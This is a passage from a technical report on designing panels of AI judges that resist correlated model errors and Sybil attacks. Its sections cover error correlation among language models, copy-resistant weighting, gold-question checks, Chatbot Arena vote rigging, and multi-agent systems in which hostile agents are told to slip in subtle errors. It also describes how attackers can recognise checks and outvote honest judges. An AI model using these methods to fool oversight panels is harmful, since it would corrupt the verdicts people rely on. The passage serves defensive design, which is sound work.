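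AI agents often share underlying models. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 leading AI agents and found that nearly all of them relied on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families.

### How many independent judges a panel is worth

Survey statisticians have a formula for this kind of overlap. If m judges are equally accurate and the errors of any two have correlation r, the panel is worth

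m / (1 + r(m − 1))

independent judges. To see why, let v be the variance of one judge's error. The average of m independent errors has variance v/m. Correlation between the errors raises this to (v/m) × (1 + r(m − 1)), because the shared part doesn't cancel out. Dividing v by the result gives the effective number of judges.

At r = 0.33, ten judges are equivalent to 2.5 independent judges, and a hundred are equivalent to about three. Adding more judges can't raise that number above 1/r, or 3.03.

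The formula can also correct an overconfident verdict. In the earlier example, ten judges with independent evidence each favoured "yes" by four to one, which gave combined odds of more than a million to one. If their errors had a correlation of 0.33, the ten would count as 2.5 independent judges, and the combined odds would be about 33 to one.

### How often different models make the same mistakes

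Different models often make the same mistakes, so using several of them helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while choosing at random among the three wrong answers would give 33%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models.

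Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models, with the more capable ones making more similar mistakes. Their measure corrects for chance agreement, which makes accurate models look more alike than they are. For example, two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions. Models acting as judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. A panel may therefore be too lenient towards an agent that runs on the same model as its judges.

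Several papers measured the correlation between models' errors on different tasks. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had models decide whether one sentence followed from another. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had them pick the better of two answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested forecasts, and Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation*, asked for rough estimates of quantities.

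| Panel | Source | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 judges built from 5 small open models | Hossain and colleagues | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| 9 models from 7 families | Kohli | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | Hossain and colleagues | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| GPT, Claude and Gemini | *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| 30 answers, each from a different open model | Fortuna and Bertalanič | 0.59 | 1.7 |
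| 30 answers from one open model | Fortuna and Bertalanič | 0.91 | 1.1 |

The tasks differ too much to rank these panels, but none is worth even four independent judges. For comparison, human forecasters' errors typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3. At a correlation of 0.2, three people are worth 2.1 independent forecasters.

These correlations also depend on the answer key. If the key is wrong and every model gives the right answer, the models appear to share an error. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5% of their questions as possibly having a wrong answer in the key, and removing those questions changed the models' shared error only slightly.

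Kohli's panel was right 72% of the time, about the same as its best member. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong on 9% of the questions. The established reweighting methods Kohli tried closed at most 11% of the gap, even with access to the correct answers. Reweighting can keep copies from dominating a panel, but it can't supply information that none of the judges has.

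When Fortuna and Bertalanič let copies of a model debate for three rounds, the spread of their answers shrank by 93%, but the error they shared stayed the same. An operator who took this agreement as a sign of accuracy would be misled.

A majority vote can do worse than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. The majority was right 84.3% of the time, and the best single model 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

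The effective number summarises how much information a panel holds, but it doesn't predict how often the majority will be right. Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five weaker open ones, which raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. On one set of questions, this mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, while GPT, Claude and Grok alone reached 93.3%. On a set of safety questions where the leading models were less accurate, the mixed panel did better, by 71.3% to 68.0%.

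An average correlation can also understate how often every model fails on the same problem. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 maths problems. All 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%, although the correlations between pairs of models predicted only about 2%. No vote among these models could have solved those problems, so a panel needs some checks that don't rely on language models, such as running the code.

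### Why agreement alone can't reveal copying

The measurements so far concern judges who share a model. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, starts from a more general question: when does another report add evidence? Bara calls a report an epistemic Sybil if it adds no information about the truth beyond the reports already admitted. In symbols,

I(Θ; Z | R) = 0,

where Θ is the fact in question, R the admitted reports and Z the new one. I is mutual information, the amount by which learning Z would reduce the uncertainty of someone who already had R.

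This definition doesn't depend on who wrote a report or how it is worded. An honest judge who paraphrases an admitted report is an epistemic Sybil, but a second identity run by the same party isn't one if it brings new test results.

Bara proves that the reports alone can't generally show whether judges copied each other or reached the same answer independently. Suppose "safe" and "unsafe" are equally likely beforehand, and two judges, each right 70% of the time, both report "safe". If their errors are independent, the probability of "safe" rises to about 84%, but if one judge copied the other, it is only 70%.

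- If the second judge copied the first, the second report adds nothing, and the probability of "safe" is 0.70.
- If the judges worked independently, the probability is 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.49/0.58, or 0.845.

A rule that uses only the two reports must give the same answer in both cases. The best compromise is halfway, at about 0.772, which is off by 0.072 in each case. To do better, the designer needs to know where the reports came from. Knowing each judge's accuracy isn't enough, since the example already assumes it.

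Knowing the origin doesn't settle how much each report should count, because several judges who read the same document aren't always redundant. One may notice a figure that another misread. Bara models each report as the truth plus two errors: one in the document, with variance σ², and one in the judge's reading of it, with variance ν². If the reading errors are independent, the average of m reports has an error variance of

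σ² + ν²/m.

Adding readers reduces the reading error but not any error in the document. The correlation between two reports is r = σ²/(σ² + ν²), and the effective-number formula then holds exactly. *Split the Labor* (Wu, 2026) had already used the same discount as an approximation for sources with a common origin. Bara's model justifies it exactly, but only for normally distributed errors that are all equally correlated.

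### Thirty-two readings of one memo

Bara tested these ideas with more than 20,000 calls to a small language model. Each call gave the model a short memo about a company and asked it to estimate the company's total quarterly revenue. The memo gave one part of the revenue directly, another as a percentage of the first, and a third as growth over an earlier figure. The companies were invented, so the model couldn't know the answers from its training, and the memos contained random errors.

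In a calibration run, the memo accounted for about a third of the variance in each report's error, which gives r = 0.33.

Bara then combined 1 to 32 readings of the same memo under two rules, one that treated the readings as independent and one that accounted for their shared source. Each rule produced an interval that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time. With one reading, both intervals contained it 94.0% of the time. With 32, the first rule's interval was so narrow that it contained the true revenue only 26.3% of the time. The second rule's interval contained it at least 85% of the time, however many readings were combined.

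The gap between the rules depended on the number of sources. When all 16 reports came from one memo, the two rules' intervals contained the truth 40.0% and 86.0% of the time. When each of the 16 reports came from a separate memo, both rules' intervals contained the truth 92.7% of the time.

The source-aware rule fell short of 95% partly because the copies also made similar reading errors, with a correlation of 0.719. Including this correlation in the formula raises the correlation between whole reports from 0.33 to about 0.81, so a hundred readings by one model count as only 1.2 independent reports instead of about three. With this correction, interval coverage was within about a percentage point of 95%. Bara decided to test the correction only after the simpler rule had failed, but estimated its size from separate data.

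The last experiment tried treating similar texts as copies. Each set of four reports was based on either one memo or four. Bara replaced the explanation in each report with standard text, in either similar or different wording, and left the estimates unchanged. A program then grouped the reports in each set by the similarity of their explanations. Using different wording instead of similar wording raised the average number of groups by 1.43. Using four memos instead of one raised it by 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. No similarity threshold worked, because each one either merged at least 85% of the pairs it should have separated or separated at least 85% of the pairs it should have merged.

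An attacker with a language model can reword a report with almost no effort, which is a serious problem for any panel that removes duplicates by comparing text. But the experiments used one small model, one type of invented document and a deliberately artificial rewording, so the effects may be weaker or stronger in other settings.

The source-aware rule was also given the true origin of every report. On a real panel, judges might have to declare their own sources, and those who share a source would gain weight by hiding it. Bara leaves open how to make honest declarations worthwhile. Different documents aren't necessarily independent either, since two news articles may both repeat a third without naming it.

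### Weights that copies can't inflate

Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, propose a way to share out influence when some items are near-copies of others. Their main example is posts in a news feed, but the method works for anything with a measurable distance between items. They require a rule to have these properties:

- Every item gets some weight.
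- Items in equivalent positions get equal weight, and near-copies get nearly equal weight.
- Small changes to the items cause only small changes in the weights.
- Adding copies of an item hardly affects the weights of distant items.

One rule that satisfies them starts by linking all items within a chosen distance of each other. Items with the same neighbours form a class, where each item counts as its own neighbour. The rule gives each class an equal share of the weight and splits that share equally among the class's members. It repeats this for every distance up to a limit α and averages the results, so the outcome doesn't depend on a single cut-off.

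Suppose a panel has five very different judges, each with 20% of the weight, and somebody adds 95 exact copies of the fifth. With equal weights, that judge and its copies would hold 96% of the weight. Under the class rule, they would still hold 20% together, or about 0.2% each.

Berriaud and colleagues prove that inexact copies, however many there are, have a combined weight no greater than what the original and its neighbours held before the copies were added, plus an amount that grows with the copies' distance from the original. This limit is loose, so the copies' actual weight may be much lower. In the example, the limit is 25% if the copies' distance from the original is at most 0.1% of α, but at 1.6% of α it reaches 100% and rules nothing out.

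The choice of distance measure matters more than the choice of rule. Bara's experiment suggests that paraphrased copies will pass as separate judges if the designer measures distance by wording. Measuring it by agreement will make two excellent judges look like copies, because both are usually right. Comparing judges' errors on questions with known answers avoids both problems, although very accurate judges must answer many questions before they make enough errors to compare.

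### Credit for the group first, then its members

*Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) deals with copies in markets that pay people for training data. These markets often pay each contributor their Shapley value, which is the average value they add over all the orders in which contributors could join.

Suppose a model is worth 1 with data from both A and B, and nothing otherwise. Each contributor gets 1/2. If A splits its data between two accounts and the model needs the data from both, there are three essential contributors, who get 1/3 each. A's accounts collect 2/3 in total, although A has added nothing.

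Burnat and Davidson group contributions when evidence links them, calculate the credit for each group, and then divide it among the group's members. If A's accounts form one group, A gets 1/2 again. In their simulations, an attacker who copied data across several accounts earned 1.74 times the honest payment without grouping and 0.96 times with it.

Grouping by similar data doesn't help when an attacker splits a dataset into parts that don't overlap. The attacker earned 1.60 times the honest payment without grouping and 1.61 times with it. Only information about who owned the accounts removed the gain.

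Grouping accounts incorrectly can help an attacker. If a group mistakenly contains one honest contributor and nine of the attacker's accounts, and the members share its credit equally, the attacker gets 90% of that credit. With many such mistakes, the attacker's earnings rose to 2.46 times the honest payment. Splitting each group's credit according to how many distinct data items each member supplied reduced this effect by more than half.

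A panel can group judges by model in the same way. Suppose 50 judges run one model and have an error correlation of 0.9 with one another, five other judges run five different models, and all remaining pairs have a correlation of 0.4. When correlations differ, the effective number is

(sum of all weights)² / (sum of wᵢ × wⱼ × rᵢⱼ over all i and j),

where wᵢ is judge i's weight and rᵢⱼ is the correlation between judges i and j, with rᵢᵢ = 1. If all 55 judges have equal weight, the panel is worth 1.2 independent judges. If the 50 copies share the weight of one judge, it is worth 2.0. Grouping removes most of the harm done by the copies, but the panel is still worth only two judges because the six models share many errors.

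Grouping by model creates a similar vulnerability. If a group's members share its weight equally, an attacker can take most of it by registering nine identities that run the same model as one honest judge. Dividing the weight according to credit, and giving newcomers very little credit to start, makes this attack slower and more expensive.

### What to record about each judge

A designer can't estimate these overlaps without records of what each judge runs on, who operates it and what it read.

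| Record | What it can reveal | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Model, version, instructions and tools | Judges likely to make the same mistakes | A reseller may supply a different model from the one it advertises |
| Operator, and whoever pays for the judge | Several identities run by one party | Companies can set up subsidiaries |
| Documents, tool results and other verdicts the judge read | Verdicts that derive from the same evidence root, or original source | Judges can gain weight by hiding a shared source |

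The designer should also record which model the agent under review runs on, because of the favouritism that Goel and colleagues found.

Declarations about models need checking. An audit in *KBF* (2026) found that 7 of 28 services reselling access to language models gave answers inconsistent with the model they advertised. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) describes a cheap test that repeatedly asks for one-word answers, such as a random number between 1 and 100. Models differ in which answers they give most often, so the tester can compare the pattern of answers with a trusted sample.

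Across 165 models, the test rejected 7.3% of genuine models and accepted 7.3% of impostors when Bruckner set the threshold to make the two error rates equal. Honest judges would fail at that rate too, so a failure should lead to a closer look rather than expulsion. The test also requires direct access to the model with any hidden reasoning switched off, which many judges may not allow.

The operator can make records of sources more reliable by supplying the documents through its own system and logging which ones each judge opens. Judges should submit their verdicts before seeing anyone else's, since a judge who has read other verdicts may be repeating them. Wu suggests storing each judgement with the hypothesis it concerns, how reliable it is, the reasoning behind it and where the evidence came from.

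Correlations between judges' errors provide a check that doesn't depend on declarations. Hossain and colleagues recommend estimating these correlations from a small set of trusted examples. Two judges that declare different models and operators but keep making the same unusual mistakes deserve the kind of investigation used to find linked accounts.

The panel can then report the number of distinct models, operators and evidence roots beside each vote. If 18 of 20 judges approve a payment, but all 18 use the same model and rely on the same invoice, a person should check the invoice before the payment is sent.

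## Letting judges earn weight on checked answers

Knowing which judges share a model or a document shows how many separate opinions a panel holds, but not which judges are accurate. To reward accuracy, the panel has to measure it. Crowdsourcing sites have long dealt with this problem, because they pay large numbers of strangers to label images, sort documents or classify sentences and have to work out whose work is accurate.

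### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Dawid and Skene published the standard method in 1979, and it needs no correct answers. For yes-or-no questions on which each judge has a single level of accuracy, it works like this:

1. Take the majority answer to each question as a first guess at the truth.
2. Estimate each judge's accuracy as the share of questions on which the judge gave that answer.
3. Work out the answers again, weighting each judge by the log-odds of their estimated accuracy.
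4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the answers stop changing.

Scoring judges by how often they agree with the majority is reasonable if they err independently. When five such judges are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right on 94% of questions, so a judge who often disagrees with it is probably inaccurate.

Now suppose one party adds six identities that all give the same wrong answer every time. They cast six of the eleven votes, so the first guess is wrong on every question. In step 2, the six Sybils score 100%, while the honest judges score about 20% because they agree with the Sybils only by mistake. An accuracy of 20% has negative log-odds, so in step 3 and every later round, the honest votes count in reverse and add support to the wrong answers.

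The method fails because it assumes that judges err independently. Six independent judges with 80% accuracy would agree unanimously on only about 26% of questions, so the method rates six judges who always agree as perfect. A careful party could have its Sybils answer 99 questions correctly and lie on the hundredth. The method would then estimate the honest judges' accuracy at about 79%, which looks normal, but the panel would still follow the Sybils on the question that mattered.

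Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman (2017) prove in *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* that if colluders outnumber the honest workers on every question and always give the wrong answer, majority voting gets every question wrong, even if the honest workers never make a mistake. The same is true of the Dawid-Skene approach if it starts from the majority.

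They also prove a limit on every method that uses only the votes and treats all identities alike. In the simplest case, one honest judge faces one adversary who always says the opposite, so every question is tied and nothing in the votes shows who is right. More generally, k colluders can create this kind of tie on any set of questions that at most k honest workers have answered. In the worst case, at least half of those questions come out wrong.

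Kleindessner and Awasthi's *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries* presents a method that needs no known answers and works even if almost half the workers collude perfectly. This is a strong result for a site that can limit each person to one account, but on an open panel an attacker can get past half by registering more identities.

### Looking for suspicious voting patterns

Jagabathula and colleagues propose two ways of finding bad workers from their votes. In the first, the workers on each side of a disputed question split a penalty of 1 equally, and a worker's score is their average penalty. If nine workers say "safe" and two say "unsafe", the nine get 1/9 each and the two get 1/2 each. This catches isolated bad workers, but six Sybils facing five honest judges would get 1/6 each and the honest judges 1/5 each, so the operator would remove the honest judges.

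For each disputed question, the second algorithm gives each side's whole penalty to one member. It spreads these penalties as evenly as it can and adds up each judge's total. Suppose 100 honest judges share 300 questions, with five answering each one, and six Sybils contradict them on all 300. The honest judges get about three penalties each and the Sybils get 50 each. But if the same five honest judges answer everything, they get 60 penalties each and look worse than the Sybils. The attacker can also spread its votes over 100 identities, which reduces its penalties to about three per identity. The method therefore works best when a few Sybils answer many questions and a large group of honest judges shares the work.

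Jagabathula and colleagues tested it on five public collections of crowdsourced labels. Removing up to ten workers raised the accuracy of majority voting by an average of 3.7%. In one collection, where workers judged whether documents were relevant to a topic, accuracy rose from 74.3% to 80.5% after two workers were removed. These figures use the best number of removals for each collection, which an operator couldn't identify without the correct answers, so the gain in practice would probably be smaller. Many of the removed workers had given almost every question the same label or had answered without regard to the truth, which looks more like carelessness than a planned attack.

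### Questions with known answers

Most crowdsourcing sites also mix in "gold questions", whose answers they already know. Suppose the five honest judges and six Sybils each get 20 of these. An honest judge gets about 16 right. Under the reputation score from the first section, which starts with one good and one bad outcome, that judge scores 17/22 and has a log-odds weight of 1.22. A Sybil that gets all 20 wrong scores 1/22, which would give it a negative weight, so the panel sets its weight to zero. Adding more such Sybils changes nothing, because the panel checks each identity against the known answers instead of against the other identities.

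This protection disappears if the Sybils can recognise the checks. If they answer all 20 correctly and lie on everything else, each gets a weight of 3.04. Their combined weight is then 18.3, against 6.1 for the honest judges.

Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, studied workers who pool their knowledge of which questions are checks. Known answers are expensive to produce, so a site usually has a small set of checks and shows each one to many workers. Each check therefore appears more often than an ordinary question, and workers who share what they have seen can notice this.

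The team simulated the effect on the logs of a real project in which 336 workers had classified political sentences. The simulated workers put effort only into questions that their shared records marked as likely checks. Their average accuracy on the checks stayed above 70%, the site's cutoff for rejecting workers. When checks were scarce, or when each ordinary question needed only a few answers, workers eventually finished in about a fifth of the original time. On a larger project, where 4.3% of the questions were checks, they saved about half their time and their accuracy on the checks fell by 4%.

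These simulations assume that every worker takes part. Checco and colleagues estimate that if only 10% did, those workers would save almost no time. That is reassuring for a site whose workers don't know one another, but on an open panel one party may run most of the identities.

Real workers behaved much better than the simulated ones. In a test with 244 people from 46 countries, some workers saw accurate warnings about which questions were checks. They spent more time on those questions but didn't neglect the others. Their average accuracy per page was 87.3%, compared with 79.4% for workers without warnings. Warnings that were often missing or uncertain made no measurable difference. The participants knew that the task's designer had supplied the warnings, which may have encouraged good behaviour. An attacker who programs Sybils to lie has no reason to put effort into the unchecked questions.

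Checco and colleagues also examined several defences:

- Raising the share of checks from 4.4% to 12.4% makes them harder to recognise, but they estimate that it would add 54% to the cost of the project.
- Always showing the least-used check made no significant difference, probably because the set was still small.
- Keeping the same workers for longer helps, since fewer people then need an entry test and the site reuses its checks less often.
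- Generating a new check each time would be ideal if the new questions were different enough from one another, but it takes careful design.

### Rewarding only the votes that helped

A judge can also build a good record by repeating what everyone already knows. Yu, Shi and colleagues, in *DSybil*, designed a recommendation system that gives no credit for this. Each user has their own list of how far to trust other identities. Call the user Alice, and suppose she wants to read good news stories. Other people vote for stories they like, and after reading a story Alice reports whether it was good. With the paper's suggested settings, the system follows these rules:

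1. Every identity starts with zero trust. A story is well supported if the trust of its voters adds up to at least 1.
2. If any stories are well supported, the system recommends one of them. Otherwise it picks a story at random.
3. If a story picked at random turns out to be good, those of its voters who have no trust yet share 0.5 points equally. The system then doubles the trust of everyone who voted for it.
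4. If a recommended story turns out to be bad, the system halves the trust of everyone who voted for it.

Nobody gains when a well-supported story turns out to be good, because Alice would have found it anyway and another vote for it didn't help her. The Influence Limiter, described earlier, similarly measures how much each rating improved the prediction.

The system's guarantee depends on this restriction. If every correct vote earned trust, a million Sybils could vote for popular stories until each had a full point, and each could then get one bad story recommended. A trial period wouldn't prevent this, and votes during the trial don't help Alice.

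The number of Sybils matters little under these rules. If a good story has 1,000 voters without trust, each gets 0.001 points, and an honest voter among them needs ten more doublings to reach 1. With a billion voters, each gets a billionth of a point, and the honest voter needs 30 doublings. A million times as many Sybils delay the honest voter by only 20 useful votes.

Yu and colleagues turn this into a limit on the number of bad stories Alice can expect to read, whatever the attackers do:

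(1 + 2p)/(pf) × D × log₂(4(W + M)), with the logarithm rounded up.

Here p is the minimum share of stories that are good, W is the largest number of honest voters on any story, and M is the largest number of Sybils on any story. D is the smallest number of honest people with Alice's taste whose combined votes cover a fraction f of the good stories. The system doesn't need any of these values as inputs.

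Suppose half the stories are good, five people cover 60% of them, and no story has more than about 30,000 honest voters. With ten million Sybils per story, the limit is about 870 bad stories over Alice's whole time on the site, and with ten billion it is 1,200. The paper also proves that no algorithm can improve on D log M by more than a constant factor when p is fixed.

The guarantee is useful only if D is small. Yu and colleagues checked this on a year of data from Digg, a news site where users voted for stories. The data covered 496,622 users, 36,103 stories and 44.7 million votes. Even when only one user in 100 shared Alice's taste, fewer than five of these like-minded users covered 60% of the stories. If everyone had voted equally often, it would have taken at least 240. So few were needed because a small number of people voted on a very large number of stories.

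The team then calculated the worst case for a user who reads 20 stories a day from a daily choice of 100 good and 100 bad ones. With up to ten billion Sybils voting on each story, at most about 12% of the stories she read would be bad. If she had used the system for a day before the attack began, the limit fell to about 6%, and after a month to about 4%. Without any attack, 1.3% were bad. The attack figures are mathematical limits for an artificial mix of stories, and the example attacks the team simulated did less damage.

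DSybil's full guarantee doesn't carry over to a panel of judges, because Alice can skip a doubtful story and read another, while a panel usually has to rule on the code change it is given. DSybil also counts every bad story equally, but a single false verdict on a large payment could matter more than a hundred small errors. The reward rule is still worth copying, so a newcomer should gain little or no credit for joining trusted judges who already agree by a wide margin.

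That rule slows honest newcomers, and attackers can exploit it. Yu and colleagues describe a "choking attack", in which Sybils that have earned some trust vote for good stories until those stories have so much support that honest voters can no longer gain by voting for them. The formula for the limit already accounts for this attack.

### When people rate too little to build a record

DSybil needs users with long histories, but *Iolaus* (Molavi Kakhki, Kliman-Silver and Mislove, 2013) reports that only 15% of users in its data from the business review site Yelp had written more than five reviews. Iolaus therefore weights raters by their social links, using the version of maximum flow described earlier, in which all of an attacker's identities share a single capacity.

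Iolaus also converts each person's ratings into ranks among that person's own ratings. If someone has rated only one business, that rating counts as a neutral 0.5, even if it was five stars, so buying a favourable review from an occasional user achieves little. In simulated attacks on Yelp data from Boston and San Francisco, businesses that used Sybils or bought ratings moved up the rankings much less than under SumUp, an earlier defence. Iolaus was slightly less accurate than Yelp's own ratings, putting two businesses in the same order as a given user did with a probability of about 0.70, compared with 0.71 to 0.72. The method requires a network of real friendships, which the operators of AI judges may not have.

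### Model rankings, fact-checks and conference reviews

Chatbot Arena, the model-ranking site described earlier, shows what can happen when voters don't have to earn their weight. Two studies in 2025 tested its ranking on offline copies to avoid contaminating the real one. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that, without bot protection and other defences, roughly a thousand votes could alter the ranking, counting only votes that appeared to involve the attacker's target model. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, put the total number of votes needed to gain one place this way at more than 10,000 for a low-ranked model and more than 20,000 for a high-ranked one.

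Min and colleagues also found a form of manipulation that needs far fewer votes. The site calculates all models' scores together, so a vote on any pair can change a third model's rank. In a simulation based on about 1.7 million past votes, a few hundred manipulated votes, less than 0.06% of the total, were enough to improve a model's rank.

The site already looked for bots and unusual voting patterns. Its developers then worked with the team behind the first study to add further defences, and in early 2025 they were introducing logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to block automated visitors. The study's analysis suggests the defences make manipulation substantially more expensive, but a person who gets past them can still vote without having shown any judgement.

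Known answers are harder to find for such comparisons because people can reasonably prefer either reply. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) suggests checking annotators on pairs where the better answer is highly certain. This should expose people who vote at random, but these pairs may be too easy to show who can judge difficult pairs.

New contributors to X's Community Notes can only rate other people's notes at first. They gain the right to write notes once their ratings have matched the eventual outcomes often enough. X has also admitted AI note writers since 2025, and they must earn that right too. Human raters still decide which notes appear, which is a sensible way to let machines contribute without giving them a vote. However, the raters' standing depends on agreement with the consensus, the standard that failed in Truong and colleagues' simulation.

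Academic conferences usually trust reviewers because of their past work, so an impostor can start with a reputation that somebody else earned. Shah and colleagues reported in 2025 that dishonest researchers had created fake reviewer profiles at AI conferences to influence how papers were evaluated. If reviewers had to earn their weight on checked answers under each new account, using someone else's name would help an impostor much less. This would be difficult for conferences, which rarely have an agreed correct answer for whether to accept a paper.

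### How many checks

The number of checks determines how many guessers pass by luck. The table assumes yes-or-no questions, a pass mark of 70%, and honest judges who are right 80% of the time.

| Checked questions | Guessers who pass, out of 1,000 | Honest judges who fail, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 172 | 12 |
| 20 | 58 | 9 |
| 50 | 3 | 3 |
| 100 | Fewer than 1 | Fewer than 1 |

*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of checks should equal the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. A judge who gives 10,000 verdicts would get 100 checks, which is plenty. A judge who gives 100 would get only 10, and an attacker with 1,000 guessing identities could expect 172 of them to pass. The rule is meant for estimating workers' accuracy, so an open panel should also set a minimum. If identities are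 easy to create, requiring 50 checks before a judge gets substantial weight seems reasonable.

The checks also need a balance of safe and unsafe changes. If 95% of code changes are safe, an identity that always says "safe" will be right on 95% of randomly chosen checks and will outscore an honest judge with 80% accuracy. To reduce that identity's score to 50%, the panel can use equal numbers of safe and unsafe changes, or calculate accuracy separately for each and average the two.

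### How secret

The most secure check is an ordinary question that the operator chooses after the verdicts are in. No list can leak beforehand, and judges can't tell which answers will count. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (2016) analyses a related approach, in which the operator personally judges a small number of items after the raters have finished. This approach can find nearly the best items even if most raters are unreliable or colluding, provided some minimum share is reliable and makes independent errors. A flood of identities reduces that share, so the panel still needs an entry price.

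Random checks are a weak defence against somebody who wants to sway a single verdict. If the operator checks 5% of verdicts, a false one has a 95% chance of going unchecked. The operator should check every verdict above a certain value and a random sample of the rest.

If the panel uses a prepared set of checks, each one should appear about as often as an ordinary question. Suppose five judges answer each ordinary question, and the panel wants to give 100 judges 20 checks each. Those 2,000 answers require 400 different checks. With only 50, each would appear 40 times and be easy to spot.

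Immediate feedback can also reveal which questions are checks. In Checco and colleagues' experiment, the site told workers which check they had missed as soon as they submitted a page. A panel can instead report a judge's overall score at longer intervals, although honest judges will then learn more slowly from their mistakes.

### How often to renew them

A prepared check should leave the set once it has appeared as often as an ordinary question. Checks also have to continue after a judge has earned its weight, for the same reasons that credit has to fade.

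How often a judge is checked also determines how quickly its credit can fade. In the earlier example, where judges kept 99% of their credit each round, a failed judge lost half its credit after 69 questions with known outcomes. If the panel checks only one verdict in 20 and updates credit only then, the same loss takes 1,380 verdicts. An operator who can't run more checks could let credit fade faster, with the drawbacks described earlier. It may be better to use more of the checks on judges with the most weight, since their errors do the most damage, while keeping enough for newcomers to prove themselves.

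## Testing the design and auditing it in use

An operator can test most of these rules in simulation before using them for real verdicts. The test should report both the cheapest way to reverse a verdict and the panel's accuracy when nobody attacks. The cost alone is misleading, because a panel that ignored every newcomer would be very expensive to flood but would learn nothing from good judges who arrived late.

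Prost found this trade-off when simulating a reputation system for scientific publishing. Ranking authors by the weakest of several signals caused networks of fake identities, collusion rings and floods of generated papers to lose rank once they grew beyond a small size. But it also made honest authors' ranks match the quality of their work less closely. The tests led to eight corrections before anyone had built the system.

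### Simulating floods before launch

The simulated attackers should differ in size, budget and patience, though patience takes more care to simulate. For the simplest floods, the dilution formula already gives the newcomers' share of the weight, so it is a good check on the simulator.

Suppose an attacker faces the earlier panel of 20 veterans with five points each. A new identity costs $50 and starts with one point. It earns another point for every 20 correct verdicts, up to a total of five, and each verdict costs 10 cents in computing time. The attacker can buy enough identities to outvote the veterans immediately, or buy fewer and have each one first give 80 correct verdicts to reach five points, which raises the cost per identity to $58.

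| How the veterans split | Hasty attacker | Patient attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 100 points to 0 | 101 identities, $5,050 | 21 identities, $1,218 |
| 80 to 20 | 61 identities, $3,050 | 13 identities, $754 |
| 55 to 45 | 11 identities, $550 | 3 identities, $174 |

A test with only hasty attackers would overstate the cost of an attack by a factor of three to four. With $1,000, a hasty attacker can reverse only the closest of these verdicts, while a patient one can also reverse the 80 to 20 split.

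Tests should also vary how often attackers lie. In the simulation by Truong and colleagues, raters who marked down every helpful note broke X's algorithm when they made up about 12% of the pool, while raters who did so only about 70% of the time had to exceed 20%. Lying less often could still be the better strategy against a panel that removes judges after a few errors.

The simulated questions should be as thinly covered as the real ones. When Truong and colleagues had 2,000 honest raters rate all 2,000 notes, the algorithm withheld only 1.3% of the helpful ones. When honest raters left ratings as sparse as those on the real site, it withheld a far larger share.

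The number of runs matters too. If none of 300 simulated floods reverses a verdict, the attack's true success rate could still be about 1%, which is too high for a panel that an attacker can target every day.

### Panels with a fixed membership

Two studies tested credit on panels of language models under attack, but neither allowed anyone to join or return under a new name. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, mostly used teams of five agents, three of which had instructions to slip subtle errors into their answers. Every agent started with a credibility score of 0.5. After each question, a separate model, GPT-4o mini, gave the team's answer a reward between −1 and 1 and estimated each agent's contribution. The scores then changed as follows:

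new score = old score × (1 + η × contribution × reward),

where η sets the speed of learning. A coordinating model saw these scores when it combined the agents' next answers.

The team tested this with three small open models and four sets of questions. Adding scores to the coordinator raised accuracy by 5 to 51 percentage points in almost every combination of model and question set, and lowered it by 7 in one. On multiple-choice questions about mathematics and statistics, accuracy stayed near 31% whether one or four of the five agents were hostile, while simpler methods never exceeded 24%.

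The team can withstand a hostile majority because the grades come from outside it, but its accuracy then depends on the grader. Replacing GPT-4o mini with a weaker grader cut accuracy on one set of maths problems by 54%. On programming tasks, which GPT-4o mini graded poorly, the team with credibility scores got 12% to 16% right, while a single agent that hadn't talked to the others got 32%.

A plain majority vote beat credibility scoring on maths word problems. Ebrahimi and colleagues observed that hostile agents sometimes switched to the correct answer after discussion, which helps a majority vote. A determined attacker wouldn't do that, so the experiment is weaker evidence about hostile majorities than it first appears.

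The starting score of 0.5 would also be dangerous on an open panel. Scores can't exceed 1, so the two honest agents together hold at most 2 points. If the panel added up scores, five newcomers would outweigh them. A hostile agent whose score had fallen to 0.2 could also return under a new name at 0.5.

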